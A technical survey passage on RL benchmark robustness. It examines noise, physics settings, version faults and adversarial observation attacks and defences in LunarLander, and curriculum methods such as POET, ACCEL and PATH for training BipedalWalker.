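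The difference comes from how close each command is to the engine's threshold. A side command of 0.45 would also fire an engine in 31% of frames, while a main command of −1 would keep the engine off despite this noise. Two policies could fly identically on the nominal task, one sending −0.05 for "off" and the other −1, and get very different robustness scores. The difference in scores would be real, but it would reflect how the policies encode "off" more than how well they fly. Once an engine is firing well above its threshold, noise of 0.1 matters little, because it changes the main engine's power by only about 5 percentage points, and the built-in random thrust is several times larger.

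A researcher who wants to test how well the policy flies could add the noise to the engine's power after the thresholds are applied, and only while the engine is on. A continuous PPO policy normally adds Gaussian noise to its own commands during training, which may teach it to choose "off" commands well away from the threshold. If that noise is left on during testing, the test has two sources of noise, so it is worth recording how PPO chooses its actions.

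Action numbers in the discrete variant are only labels, so noise has to replace one action with another instead of adding a number. Suppose a random choice among the four actions replaces the policy's choice with 10% probability in each frame. A policy that always selects "do nothing" then fires the main engine in 2.5% of frames, always at full power. The average unwanted thrust is 2.5% of full power, compared with 16% in the example above. Matching that example would require a replacement probability of about 66%. "Noise of 0.1" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the variant and the method. Repeating the previous action is easier to compare because it works the same way in both variants.

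### What an attacker can differentiate

An attacker who can read the policy's network can calculate which small change to the observation would alter the output most. A DQN policy outputs an estimated value for each of the four actions. These values change smoothly with the observation, but the chosen action stays the same until another action's value becomes the highest, and then an engine switches fully on or off. The attacker therefore tries to raise another action's value above that of the chosen action, and an attempt that falls just short has no effect in that frame.

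In the continuous variant, the attacker can differentiate the commands themselves. With SAC, the attacker can also use the network that estimates the value of actions to look for the command that seems most harmful. But because of the thresholds, moving a side command from 0 to 0.4 has no effect on the craft, whereas the smaller move from 0.45 to 0.55 fires an engine. An attack that maximises the change in the command may therefore leave the craft unaffected, and a policy could look robust for that reason. Box2D doesn't provide derivatives of the craft's later motion, so the attacker needs a learned estimate or trial and error to find out whether a changed command leads to a crash.

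An attacker can also alter the commands on their way to the engines. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) describes such an attack, with a limit on the total change. On Lunar Lander, the attack made most of its changes to the up-down command rather than the left-right one. This fits the source code, where the main engine's average push is about seven times as strong as a side engine's.

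### Gravity, wind and turbulence

LunarLander has built-in settings for three changes to its physics:

| Setting | Default | Documented range |
|---|---|---|
| `gravity` | −10 | −12 to 0 |
| `wind_power` | 15, with wind off | 0 to 20 |
| `turbulence_power` | 1.5, with wind off | 0 to 2 |

The version 2 code accepts only gravity values strictly between −12 and 0, so a researcher can approach weightlessness but not set it exactly. Even close to −12, the main engine's average thrust is about 1.46 times the craft's weight, so a failure under strong gravity is not simply due to an engine that is too weak to slow the fall. With throttled engines, weak gravity causes a different problem. The lowest throttle, half power, supports 87% of the craft's weight at the default gravity, so the craft still sinks. In gravity weaker than about −8.7, it supports more than the full weight, and a policy has to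 switch the engine on and off to hold a steady descent.

The wind and turbulence ranges are only recommendations, and the version 2 code prints a warning for values outside them. Neither setting has any effect unless the researcher also sets `enable_wind` to true. Someone who raises `wind_power` to 20 but leaves `enable_wind` off will test the policy in still air and may conclude that it is robust to wind.

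The wind is a sideways force that changes from frame to frame:

$$F(t)=W\tanh\big(\sin(2k(t+C))+\sin(\pi k(t+C))\big)$$

$W$ is the wind power, $t$ counts frames, $k$ is 0.01, and $C$ is a random starting point between −9999 and 9999. The two sine waves have periods of about 314 and 200 frames, and their sum never repeats exactly. The wind changes direction roughly every two and a half seconds and dies down about every eleven seconds. The tanh function limits the force to about 0.96$W$. Turbulence follows the same formula with its own random starting point, but it rotates the craft instead of pushing it. Wind and turbulence both stop while a leg is touching the ground.

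At the default wind power of 15, the strongest gusts push with a force of about 29% of the craft's weight. A side engine can't match this, because its force at full power averages 12 on the same scale as $W$. To hold position against such a gust, the policy has to tilt the craft about 16 degrees into the wind and use the main engine. A policy that has learned to correct drift with the side engines alone will therefore fail in strong wind, however quickly it reacts. The simulated wind is simpler than real wind because its force doesn't depend on the craft's speed or tilt.

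### Faults that affect measurements

The Farama Foundation lists two known faults that remain in version 3. The observation uses inconsistent units, and the side engines push at a point that shifts as the craft tilts. The code calculates that point using a distance of 17 units in the horizontal part and 14 in the vertical part, but the two should be equal for a rigid craft. As a result, a side engine turns a tilted craft more strongly than an upright one. The turning effect is about 4% stronger at 0.4 radians (23 degrees), the largest tilt that the built-in hand-written controller aims for, and about 27% stronger when the craft is lying on its side.

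The fault matters little in an ordinary landing, and it doesn't make a comparison unfair if both policies fly in the same simulator. It could matter more when a perturbation sends the craft tumbling, because the controls then respond differently from how they did in most of the policy's training. Correcting the geometry in a new copy of LunarLander would also produce a slightly different task. (*gmgn* keeps the mismatch.)

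The version history shows which returns are comparable:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Leg contact added to the observation and reward; harder initial push |
| 2 | Fuel cost added; wind and turbulence added later, in Gym 0.24 |
| 3 | New wind for each episode; a fault in resetting the physics fixed; wider stated limits for observations |

According to a comment in the version 2 code, the hand-written pilot loses about 30 points for fuel per landing, so the same landing scores higher in version 1 than in version 2. A wind setting was added in 2022 without a new version number, so "LunarLander-v2" can mean the task with or without it.

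Version 3 came out with Gymnasium 1.0.0 in October 2024. In version 2, the code set the wind's starting point only once, when it created the task. Each new episode continued the wind from where the last one had stopped, so consecutive episodes were not independent. The average return over many episodes may be about right, because the craft meets many different gusts, but the usual standard error may be too high or too low. For example, if a policy's landings all took about 550 frames, each would begin at a similar point in the cycle of strong and weak wind.

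Two policies also didn't necessarily face the same wind, even with the same episode seeds. The version 2 code drew the wind's starting point from a general random number generator that the episode seed doesn't control. Because the wind advanced only while the craft was in the air, a policy that landed faster than another met different gusts in the next episode.

The other fix addressed a repeatability problem in version 2, which removed the ground, the craft and its legs at each reset but kept the same Box2D world, the object that runs the physics. According to the Farama Foundation, this made the task non-deterministic "in particular cases". The same seed and actions could then lead to different flights. This matters when replaying a failure or comparing perturbed and unperturbed flights frame by frame, but much less when averaging over hundreds of episodes.

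The wind fault could therefore affect only results obtained from 2022 onwards with version 2's built-in wind. It can't have affected Obando-Ceron and Castro's 2020 comparison of learning algorithms or *Solving The Lunar Lander Problem under Uncertainty using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which tested version 2 with added uncertainty before the wind setting existed. The repeatability fault could in principle affect any result from version 2, but it is unlikely to have changed the conclusions of a study with 100 training runs per method.

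The version 2 code set the world's gravity when it created the task and kept the same world between episodes, so changing the stored gravity value between episodes had no effect. *gmgn*, which follows version 3, builds a new world with the stored value at every reset. A training script that changes this value to draw a new gravity for each episode would work in *gmgn*, but under version 2 it would run every episode at the original gravity and give no error message.

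The wider observation limits in version 3 don't change what the policy receives, because the version 2 code never clipped observations to the old limits. But they matter if a researcher defines noise as a share of the stated range. The velocity limits went from ±5 to ±10, so noise of 1% of the range is 0.1 in version 2 and 0.2 in version 3. For horizontal position, it rises from 0.03 to 0.05. A policy could therefore appear less robust in version 3 only because the noise was larger.

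## Attacks on what the LunarLander policy observes

A policy can crash the lander in ordinary conditions if its observations are false. In the RoAd-RL experiments, Mohan and colleagues added small, deliberate errors to the observations of three trained LunarLander policies. The attacks lowered the returns of two policies and seemed to improve the third. Some of the defences harmed performance far more than any attack did.

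### How the attacks work

In all three attacks, the attacker uses the policy's network to compute a loss, a number that typically rises as the network turns away from the action it would have chosen, and looks for a small change to the observation that raises it. (The paper doesn't define the loss for each learning algorithm.)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$\tilde o=o+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_o\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta,o)\big)$$

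Here $o$ is the true observation, $\tilde o$ is the false one, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with network weights $\theta$. The sign of each entry in the gradient $\nabla_o\mathcal{L}$ shows whether slightly increasing that input would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only these signs and moves every input by the full $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, a tilt reading of 0.10 becomes either 0.05 or 0.15.

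Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$ and recalculates the gradient after each one. This should help because the best direction may change after each step. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) ranks the inputs by their influence on the network's output and changes only the top two at each iteration.

The meaning of $\varepsilon$ depends on the engine controls. For policies with on-off engines, no single input may change by more than $\varepsilon$ (an $\ell_\infty$ limit). For policies with throttled engines, Mohan and colleagues use an $\ell_2$ limit, where the square root of the sum of the eight squared changes may be at most $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ limit is much tighter. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, an attacker who changes all eight inputs equally can move each by 0.05 under the first limit, but by only about 0.018 under the second.

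### The experiment and its score

Mohan and colleagues trained DQN and PPO on the discrete variant and SAC on the continuous one, using the default settings of the Stable-Baselines3 library. They tested each policy at five perturbation sizes: 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. At each size they ran 40 episodes with each of three seeds, for a total of 600 episodes per combination of policy, attack and defence.

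These seeds vary the test flights, not the training, so the results cover only one trained policy per algorithm.

The score is a normalised area under the curve. Let $\bar R(\varepsilon)$ be the average return at perturbation size $\varepsilon$, and $\bar R_0$ the average return of the same policy with no attack or defence. The score is then

$$\frac{1}{0.05\,\bar R_0}\int_0^{0.05}\bar R(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

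A score of 1 means that the policy lost no return on average over the range, and 0.8 means that it kept 80%. The table also gives each policy's best average over 200 consecutive training episodes.

| Policy | Best training return | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, discrete | 273.4 | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| PPO, discrete | 122.5 | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| SAC, continuous | 286.0 | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |

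If DQN's unattacked return was close to its best training figure, its score of 0.793 corresponds to an average of about 217 points, still above the solved threshold of 200. SAC's 0.590 corresponds to about 169. But an average over perturbation sizes can hide a sharp drop. If straight lines join the five measured points, DQN's score could come from a steady decline to about 160 points at the largest size, or from a policy that loses nothing up to 0.025 and then drops to about 47 points at 0.05. Anyone using this policy with a sensor of known accuracy would need the return at each perturbation size.

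### An attack that should have been stronger

PGD did less damage to DQN than FGSM did, although PGD took ten gradient steps and FGSM took only one. Mohan and colleagues suggest that one step is enough to push the observation across a sensitive boundary between actions. That would explain why FGSM works well, but not why PGD works worse. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing such attacks, an iterative attack that does worse than a single-step attack is often incorrect.

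The step size may be part of the problem. Ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$ reach the limit only if the gradient keeps the same sign throughout. An input that moves up seven times and down three times ends just $0.4\varepsilon$ from its true value, while FGSM always moves it by the full $\varepsilon$. Larger steps, clipped at the limit, would remove this disadvantage.

Another, less troubling explanation is that an attack that is slightly weaker in each frame could happen to cause a worse landing. These attacks raise the loss in the current frame without accounting for later ones, unlike an adversary trained to lower the return of a whole episode.

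Chance could also account for some of the 0.055 gap between FGSM and PGD. The results have no error bars, but if individual returns have a standard deviation of 100, the difference between two DQN scores has a standard error of about 0.025, so the gap is a little over two standard errors. Either way, 0.793 is best read as an upper limit on DQN's worst-case score, because a better attack could push it lower.

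### Why PPO seems to benefit

PPO's scores above 1 do not show that it is robust. Its best training return was 122.5, well short of 200, so the attacks disturbed a policy that had never learned to land reliably. An attack steers a policy away from its preferred actions, which does harm only if those actions were good. A policy that tends to hover above the pad, for instance, might gain from a disturbance that makes it come down. Mohan and colleagues similarly explain that small perturbations sometimes act as helpful noise, but larger ones make performance collapse. Even the highest undefended score, 1.471, would correspond to a return of only about 180 if the unattacked return was 122.5.

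Dividing by a low normal return also exaggerates losses. With outlier clipping, one of the defences, PPO scores about −16.6, compared with about −0.5 for DQN. Much of that difference may come from the divisor. An average return of −450 gives a score of −1.6 for a policy that normally earns 280, but −15 for one that normally earns 30.

A simple remedy is to test only policies that score above 200 on the nominal task, and to report actual returns and crash rates beside the normalised score. PPO would then need more training or better settings before it could be included. Its current results give almost no evidence of how well a competent PPO policy copes with false readings.

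### Defences that damage the observation

The defences all process the observation after the attack and before the policy receives it, so the policy does not need retraining. The table shows their scores against the attack that damaged DQN most and the one that damaged SAC most.

| Defence | What it does | DQN, FGSM | SAC, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.793 | 0.590 |
| Temporal smoothing | averages the last 3 observations | 0.805 | 0.752 |
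| Median smoothing | takes the median of the last 5 for each input | 0.794 | 0.656 |
| Gaussian noise | adds noise with standard deviation 0.01 | 0.728 | 0.556 |
| Feature squeezing | rounds each input to one of 16 levels | 0.547 | 0.346 |
| Outlier clipping | pulls in values far from the recent median | −0.453 | −0.846 |
| Adversarial detector | replaces a suspicious observation with the last clean one | −2.018 | −0.634 |

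The seventh defence, NormalizeClip, maps each input to between −1 and 1 using the task's stated limits. Its results are missing from the published table, although the total of 192 tested combinations includes it. It could greatly reduce the policy's performance if the policy was trained on unscaled inputs. In version 2 of the task, the stated limit for speed is ±5, so the policy would receive a fifth of the lander's true speed.

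Temporal smoothing recovers about 40% of what SAC loses under PGD. This gain is much too large to be chance variation between test flights, but DQN's gain of 0.012 under FGSM easily could be. Smoothing works when the attack keeps changing direction. If two false readings err by $+\varepsilon$ and one by $-\varepsilon$, their average is off by only $\varepsilon/3$, but if all three err in the same direction, averaging removes nothing. The attacker in this experiment computes each perturbation for the policy without smoothing, so 0.752 may be optimistic. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could perturb the readings in the same direction for several frames in a row.

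Smoothing also delays the information the policy receives. When a reading changes steadily, the average of three readings is one frame old and the median of five is two frames old. At 50 frames a second these delays are short, which may be why smoothing rarely lowers scores here. It does lower DQN's score under JSMA, from 0.920 to 0.885.

Feature squeezing has a more obvious flaw. If its 16 levels run from −1 to 1, they are 0.133 apart, so rounding can shift a reading by up to 0.067, which is more than the largest attack. A wider range makes the rounding coarser. Such rounding may do little harm to an image with thousands of pixels, but a lander's vertical speed is a single number, and the policy depends on its accuracy.

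Outlier clipping and the adversarial detector severely harm performance. DQN with the detector scores −2.018, −2.019 and −2.027 under the three attacks. Because these scores are nearly identical, the detector itself must be causing nearly all the damage. A likely reason is that the craft's readings change constantly as it descends. If the detector flags an ordinary change, it gives the policy an old observation. The true state then moves further from that observation, which makes the next reading even more likely to be flagged.

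Outlier clipping may fail at touchdown in a similar way. The leg-contact flags are 0 throughout the descent, so their recent spread is also 0. Unless the code exempts these flags, any change in them counts as an outlier, and clipping may remove the signal that the lander has touched down.

The defences listed on the library's download page differ from those in the paper, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to check which version they have. On that page, Mohan and colleagues list a statistical projection method instead of the adversarial detector, and describe outlier clipping using standard deviations. The paper uses median absolute deviations, a measure of spread less sensitive to extreme values.

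### What a change of 0.05 means

The eight inputs have different units, so the same $\varepsilon$ is a different physical error in each one. The Farama Foundation documents the factors that convert the inputs to the simulator's own units, and with them the largest perturbation works out as follows:

| Input | Conversion factor | Error at $\varepsilon=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 10 | 0.5 length units |
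| Height | 6.67 | 0.33 length units |
| Horizontal speed | 5 | 0.25 units per second |
| Vertical speed | 7.5 | 0.375 units per second |
| Tilt | 1 | 0.05 radians (2.9 degrees) |
| Rate of rotation | 2.5 | 0.125 radians per second |
| Each leg contact | none | for example 0.05 instead of 0 |

By the dimensions in *lunar_lander.py*, an error of 0.5 length units is nearly half the width of the craft's body and an eighth of the width of the pad. The error in vertical speed is about the change produced by one frame of the main engine at full power. Neither error would ruin a landing if it happened once, but the attack repeats them in every frame and can combine them. For example, the built-in hand-written pilot calculates its target tilt by adding half the horizontal position input to the horizontal speed input. Errors of 0.05 in both inputs move the target by 0.075 radians, and an opposite error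 in the tilt reading brings the total to 0.125 radians, about 7 degrees.

Unlike the other observations, the contact flags are always exactly 0 or 1 in the real task. A value such as 0.05 never appears in training, and a working contact switch would never send it. Any drop in return caused by such values reflects how the network behaves on impossible inputs. Rounding each flag to 0 or 1 removes the error completely and changes nothing in normal flight. A more realistic test would leave the flags alone or occasionally flip one.

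Mohan and colleagues do not report rescaling the inputs before the attack, so $\varepsilon$ appears to apply to the raw observation. A researcher could instead set a separate limit for each input, based on the accuracy of a plausible sensor or on how much that input varies in normal flights.

Setting the same error limit for every input is misleading on other tasks as well. In *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) added a constant error to one input at a time for a PPO policy that controls Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The return was 3,548 without error, 3,584 with an error of 0.4 in the torso's angle, and 415 with the same error in the torso's rate of rotation. They propose a method that sets a limit for each input at each moment, as large as possible while keeping the estimated loss of return within a chosen tolerance. They did not test the method on LunarLander.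 It requires a policy that outputs smooth probabilities over continuous commands, so the continuous variant of LunarLander would be the natural one to try.

### Comparing on-off and throttled engines

SAC's score of 0.590 under PGD is the lowest of any undefended policy in the study. Mohan and colleagues attribute it to the policy's continuous, differentiable output, which gives an iterative attack smooth gradients to follow. This is plausible, but the comparison with DQN can't establish it, because the two policies differ in learning algorithm as well as engine controls, as in Stopforth and Moodley's comparison. They were also attacked under different limits, and there is only one policy of each kind.

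The difference in limits actually makes SAC's result more striking. Any perturbation that satisfies the $\ell_2$ limit also satisfies the $\ell_\infty$ limit at the same $\varepsilon$, so the attacker had less freedom against SAC and still did more damage with PGD. (For JSMA the limit is less certain, because the library's page lists only the $\ell_\infty$ version.)

Under FGSM, however, SAC scores 0.967 and looks much more robust than DQN, probably because the attack on SAC was weak. A deliberate attack should do more harm than random noise of the same size, but FGSM alone reduced SAC's return by about 3%, and adding Gaussian noise as a defence increased the loss to 17%. The noise has a typical total length of 0.028 across the eight inputs, close to the average FGSM perturbation of 0.025. The lowest score over several attacks is a better guide to robustness than the score under any one of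 them, and by that measure DQN (0.793) did better than SAC (0.590).

A fairer test would attack at least ten PPO policies from each variant, all able to score above 200, using the same limit and a comparable loss.

### The highway task

Mohan and colleagues repeated the experiment on a simulated driving task, highway-v0, where the observation is 25 numbers about the traffic. The attacks had almost no effect on policies without defences. DQN's lowest score was 0.969, and SAC's scores were all slightly above 1.

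PPO scored 1.000 under every attack and with every defence in the results, including the attacks that ruined the LunarLander policies. A policy that gives the same command whatever it observes would produce this pattern. Such a policy would be unaffected by false readings only because it doesn't use true ones either. Counting how often each policy changes its action would show whether this happened.

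The defences again did more harm than the attacks. Temporal smoothing, the most reliable defence on LunarLander, cut SAC's driving score from about 1.00 to between 0.53 and 0.55, and the adversarial detector cut it to below 0.2. A defence that works on LunarLander therefore needs testing on each new task, first without an attack. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 may be a much smaller physical error in one task than in the other, so these results don't show that driving is inherently safer than landing.

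### Noise, delay and missing readings

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested whether a monitoring program can detect faults in LunarLander's readings. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights by a DQN policy with an average return of about 230. For each kind of fault, they measured over 20 flights how well the detectors told faulty frames from normal frames at the same point in a flight. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

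The random noise was scaled to the normal variation of each input, which avoids the problem of mixed units. The best detector scored 0.999 on this noise and usually detected it immediately. This may be partly because the noise also changed the contact flags, which are normally either 0 or 1, so any value in between reveals the attack.

Delayed observations were much harder to detect. Mittag and colleagues replaced each observation with one from up to ten frames earlier, and the best detector scored only 0.697. Catching 95% of the delayed frames would have meant flagging about 85% of the normal ones too. Each delayed observation is a real earlier reading, so it looks normal on its own.

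A delay can still cause large errors. Over ten frames of free fall at the default gravity, the vertical speed changes by 2 units per second, or about 0.27 on the input's scale. That is more than five times the largest perturbation in the RoAd-RL attacks. Mittag and colleagues added the noise and the delay to recorded flights, so the policy never reacted to them and their effect on its return is unknown. Gymnasium's DelayObservation tool would make it easy to test the delay's effect.

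Readings can also be missing, and a policy can use memory to compensate. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained on a version of LunarLander that omits the rate of rotation and reduces the tilt to a flag for whether the lander is roughly upright. The best type of network, which could remember earlier observations and actions, reached an average return of about 100, roughly 100 points below the best policies with full information. These policies were trained without the missing readings, so a frozen policy trained with full information would probably do worse if it lost its tilt sensor in mid-flight.

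## Training BipedalWalker on generated obstacle courses

A program generates the ground in BipedalWalker, so researchers can test a walker on as many new courses as they like. Most of the research is about which courses a walker should train on so that it can handle others. PATH, a method from 2026, produced walkers that did well on six kinds of course, including ones with wide pits and high stumps on which earlier methods scored poorly. But all six kinds came from the same generator as the training courses.

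### How a course is built

In *gmgn 0.4.3*, the Rust port of Gymnasium's tasks, the ground is 200 short steps long, and the first 20 form a starting pad. The normal version of BipedalWalker uses only slightly uneven grass, and the Hardcore version adds stumps, stairs and pits. The Farama Foundation sets the threshold for solving either version at 300 points.

Hardcore draws its obstacles from fixed ranges. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) made the ranges adjustable, so eight numbers describe a course. Stump height, pit width and stair height each have a lower and an upper limit, and the generator picks each obstacle's size at random within those limits. The number of stairs and the roughness of the ground take one number each. A random seed determines everything else, so the same eight numbers and seed always produce the same course.

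Later studies kept these settings. The table lists them in the generator's units, along with the largest values in Hardcore and the values in four test classes that each contain only one kind of obstacle.

| Parameter | Easy start | One edit | Maximum | Hardcore | Test class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Pit width | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Stair height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 | – | 2 |
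| Number of stairs | 1 | 1 | 9 | – | 5 |
| Roughness | up to 0.6 | up to 0.6 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

The pits in the test class are wider than any in Hardcore, and the ground in the roughness class is five times as rough. Hardcore is difficult mainly because it mixes obstacles in an unpredictable order.

The policy can't just memorize a course, because the observation doesn't include the robot's position and the ground changes with every new seed, as the track does in CarRacing. It has to react to its ten range-finder readings and the state of its joints. A new seed with familiar parameters tests whether the policy can handle a new arrangement of obstacles. New parameter values are a harder test, and a new kind of obstacle is harder still.

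### POET: growing courses and walkers together

POET starts with one untrained walker on flat ground and builds a collection of up to 20 courses, each with its own walker. It trains each walker on its course with evolution strategies, which tries 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network and shifts the weights towards the copies that scored well.

POET also periodically creates new courses by changing the parameters of those on which a walker already scores at least 200. It keeps a new course only if the course's starting walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy, and it favours courses that differ from earlier ones. Finally, it tests walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's current walker if another does better there.

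Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points. To check that POET's courses were difficult, they trained new walkers directly on three of them, with wide pits, rough ground and high stumps. The best of five attempts on each scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6 respectively. These walkers learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles, because they lose 100 points for falling and almost none for standing still. Gradually increasing the difficulty towards a chosen course worked for the easier targets but fell well short on the harder ones.

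The exchange of walkers seems to explain much of the difference. In one run, the walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle on its knees. POET moved a copy of it to a course with small stumps, where the copy learned to stand up and jump over them. When this copy returned to the flat course, it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the original walker after the same amount of training. Without exchange, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category, which combines high stumps, wide pits and rough ground.

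Each run took about 10 days on 256 processor cores, or some 61,000 core hours. The result was also a set of specialists. Each walker trained on one course with a fixed seed, so its success there doesn't measure robustness. Song and Schneider (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Genetic Curriculum*, trained walkers with POET and tested the best one from each run on 1,000 random Hardcore courses. It did well on its training courses but failed on 85% of the new ones. (They probably used far less computation than Wang and colleagues, so the original walkers might have done better.)

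### Regret and the positive value loss

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points only make sense for this task. Later methods replaced them with regret, the difference between the best return any policy could achieve on a course and the return of the current policy. If $R(\pi,c)$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ on course $c$, then

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,c)=\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',c)-R(\pi,c)$$

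Suppose a walker scores 10 out of a possible 15 on a course with an uncrossable pit, and 180 out of a possible 300 on a course with stumps. A search for the lowest score would select the pit, although the walker has almost nothing left to learn there. A search for the highest regret would select the stumps, where the regret is 120, compared with 5 for the pit. Using regret avoids the problem with the worst case in weightless LunarLander, where a low score may reflect an impossible task.

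The best possible return is normally unknown, so these methods estimate regret from the policy's own surprises. PPO already learns an estimate $V(s)$ of the value of each state $s$. After each step, the program can compare the prediction with what happened. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) gives this temporal-difference error as

$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

(With discounting, $\gamma$ multiplies $V(s_{t+1})$.) A positive error means that the step went better than predicted. The positive value loss of a course adds up the errors from each step onwards, sets negative totals to zero, and averages the results over the $T$ steps of the episode:

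$$\frac{\max(A_1,0)+\max(A_2,0)+\cdots+\max(A_T,0)}{T},\qquad A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

Here $A_t$ is the weighted total of the errors from step $t$ to the end of the episode, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later errors less weight. Take an episode of three steps with $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.9$. The predictions before the three steps are 10, 12 and 8, and the rewards are 2, 2 and 9. The errors are then

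- $2+12-10=4$
- $2+8-12=-2$
- $9+0-8=1$

The weighted total from the first step onwards is $4-0.9\times2+0.81\times1=3.01$. The total from the second step is $-2+0.9\times1=-1.1$, which counts as 0, and the total from the third is 1. The positive value loss is the average of these values, $(3.01+0+1)/3\approx1.34$.

A high score means that the walker recently did better than its value estimate predicted, which suggests that it can do better still. But the score can be low when the true regret is high. If the walker falls into the same pit every time, the value estimate comes to predict the fall and the errors shrink, even if a better policy could jump the pit. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, see an advantage in this, because hard courses don't take up training time until the policy has learned the skills they need. Their original score used the absolute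 size of the errors.

### PLR and ACCEL: replaying and editing courses

Prioritized level replay (PLR) generates random courses, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer for training. It also favours courses it hasn't used for a while, because their scores go out of date as the policy changes. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, modified PLR so that the policy trains only on courses from the buffer, never on new random ones. This change guarantees that the policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the policy nor the selection of courses can improve against the other. In practice, training may never reach an equilibrium, and PLR uses estimated regret.

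PLR also depends on finding useful courses by chance. The courses have eight parameters with high maximums, so most random ones are too hard for a policy early in training. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which edits good courses instead. It starts with easy ground. After training on a course from the buffer, it makes three random edits, each raising or lowering one parameter by the amount in the table above. It then tests the policy on the edited course without training, and adds the course to the buffer if the positive value loss is high enough. ACCEL relies on similar courses having similar regret.

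Ten policies per method were trained for 30,000 PPO updates, and each was tested on 100 episodes per class. On Hardcore, ACCEL averaged 236, compared with 83 for PLR and 24 for domain randomisation. The paper suggests that policies trained on too many impossible courses learn to avoid falling instead of walking, like the walkers that stopped in front of POET's obstacles. A PPO policy trained only on Hardcore for a billion steps reached 239, so ACCEL roughly matched direct training while also preparing the walker for other courses.

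ACCEL needed only one GPU and used 2.07 billion simulation steps, less than 0.5% of POET's total, a figure that *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) repeats. However, its walkers were generalists and rarely succeeded at POET's most extreme settings, solving between 0% and 12% of random courses on six of them. The comparison is harder on ACCEL because POET had solved only one seed of each setting.

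### The genetic curriculum and weaker motors

Song and Schneider chose training courses by looking for failures. A course generator normally uses a string of random numbers, and their method stores that string directly. It tests the current policy on a population of strings and keeps those on which it fails. To make new courses, it swaps sections between two failed strings and occasionally inserts random numbers. The policy then trains on the resulting set of related failures, and the search starts again. (Searching for failures in a finished walker, without training on them, is a separate problem.)

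Three SAC policies per method were tested on terrain and on motor failure. In the motor test, the obstacles stay the same, but at a random moment one motor drops to between 60% and 100% of its normal power. The table compares plain SAC with SAC plus the genetic curriculum.

| Test | Return, plain SAC | Return, genetic | Failures, plain SAC | Failures, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcore terrain | 291.8 | 304.3 | 10.2% | 4.0% |
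| Motor failure | 300.9 | 300.0 | 3.6% | 2.2% |

On Hardcore, the reduction in failures is nearly eight times its standard error. In the motor failure test it is only about twice, and with three policies per method it could easily be chance. Average returns in that test are practically the same, so return alone would not show a possible difference in falls.

The genetic curriculum's benefit was clearer in LunarLander, with ten policies per method. When an engine's maximum throttle fell to between 60% and 100% at a random moment, it reduced failures from 5.2% to 0.6%. Song and Schneider recommend a slow descent, which leaves thrust in reserve if the engine weakens.

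In both motor tests, the policies had already trained on failures of the same kind and severity. The tests therefore measure how well a policy handles a range of faults it has trained on. They don't show how a policy trained only with fully working motors would respond to a weakened knee motor.

When Song and Schneider filled the training set on Hardcore with randomly chosen failures, the failure rate rose to 24.5%, more than twice that of plain SAC. Training with an adversary that pushed the walker resulted in a 91% failure rate. Difficult courses seem to help only when they are similar enough for a skill learned on one to transfer to the next.

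### PATH: a graph from easy to hard

In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Chen (2026) make the order of difficulty explicit by arranging the courses in a graph, with an arrow from each course to the slightly harder ones that an edit can produce. The arrows point only towards larger parameter values, so a route never returns to its start. ACCEL's edits, by contrast, can make a course easier or harder, and only the scoring pushes the difficulty up.

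PATH explores this graph in two phases:

1. **Random phase.** PATH keeps 1,000 current courses, all easy at first, and trains the policy on a random selection. When the policy averages at least 150 points on a course, PATH replaces it with a random harder neighbour, one to three edits away. If the policy fails to reach 150 after 20 rounds of training, PATH abandons that route and starts a new one from an easy course.
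2. **Active phase.** Once at least 200 routes have ended, which happened after about 8,000 updates, PATH trains more often on courses with a high positive value loss. When the policy reaches 150 on some of these, PATH adds several harder neighbours of the highest-scoring ones and discards the courses with the lowest scores. One time in ten it adds new easy courses instead of training, partly so that the policy doesn't forget old skills.

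The reasoning is that random routes produce many new kinds of course at first but later keep returning to familiar ones, so it becomes more efficient to concentrate on what the policy still can't do. The experiments on wide pits fit this reasoning. The random phase alone improved quickly and then levelled off, the active phase alone started slowly and kept improving, and the combination did best. PATH also took about 100 hours per run on one GPU, compared with 160 for ACCEL and PLR.

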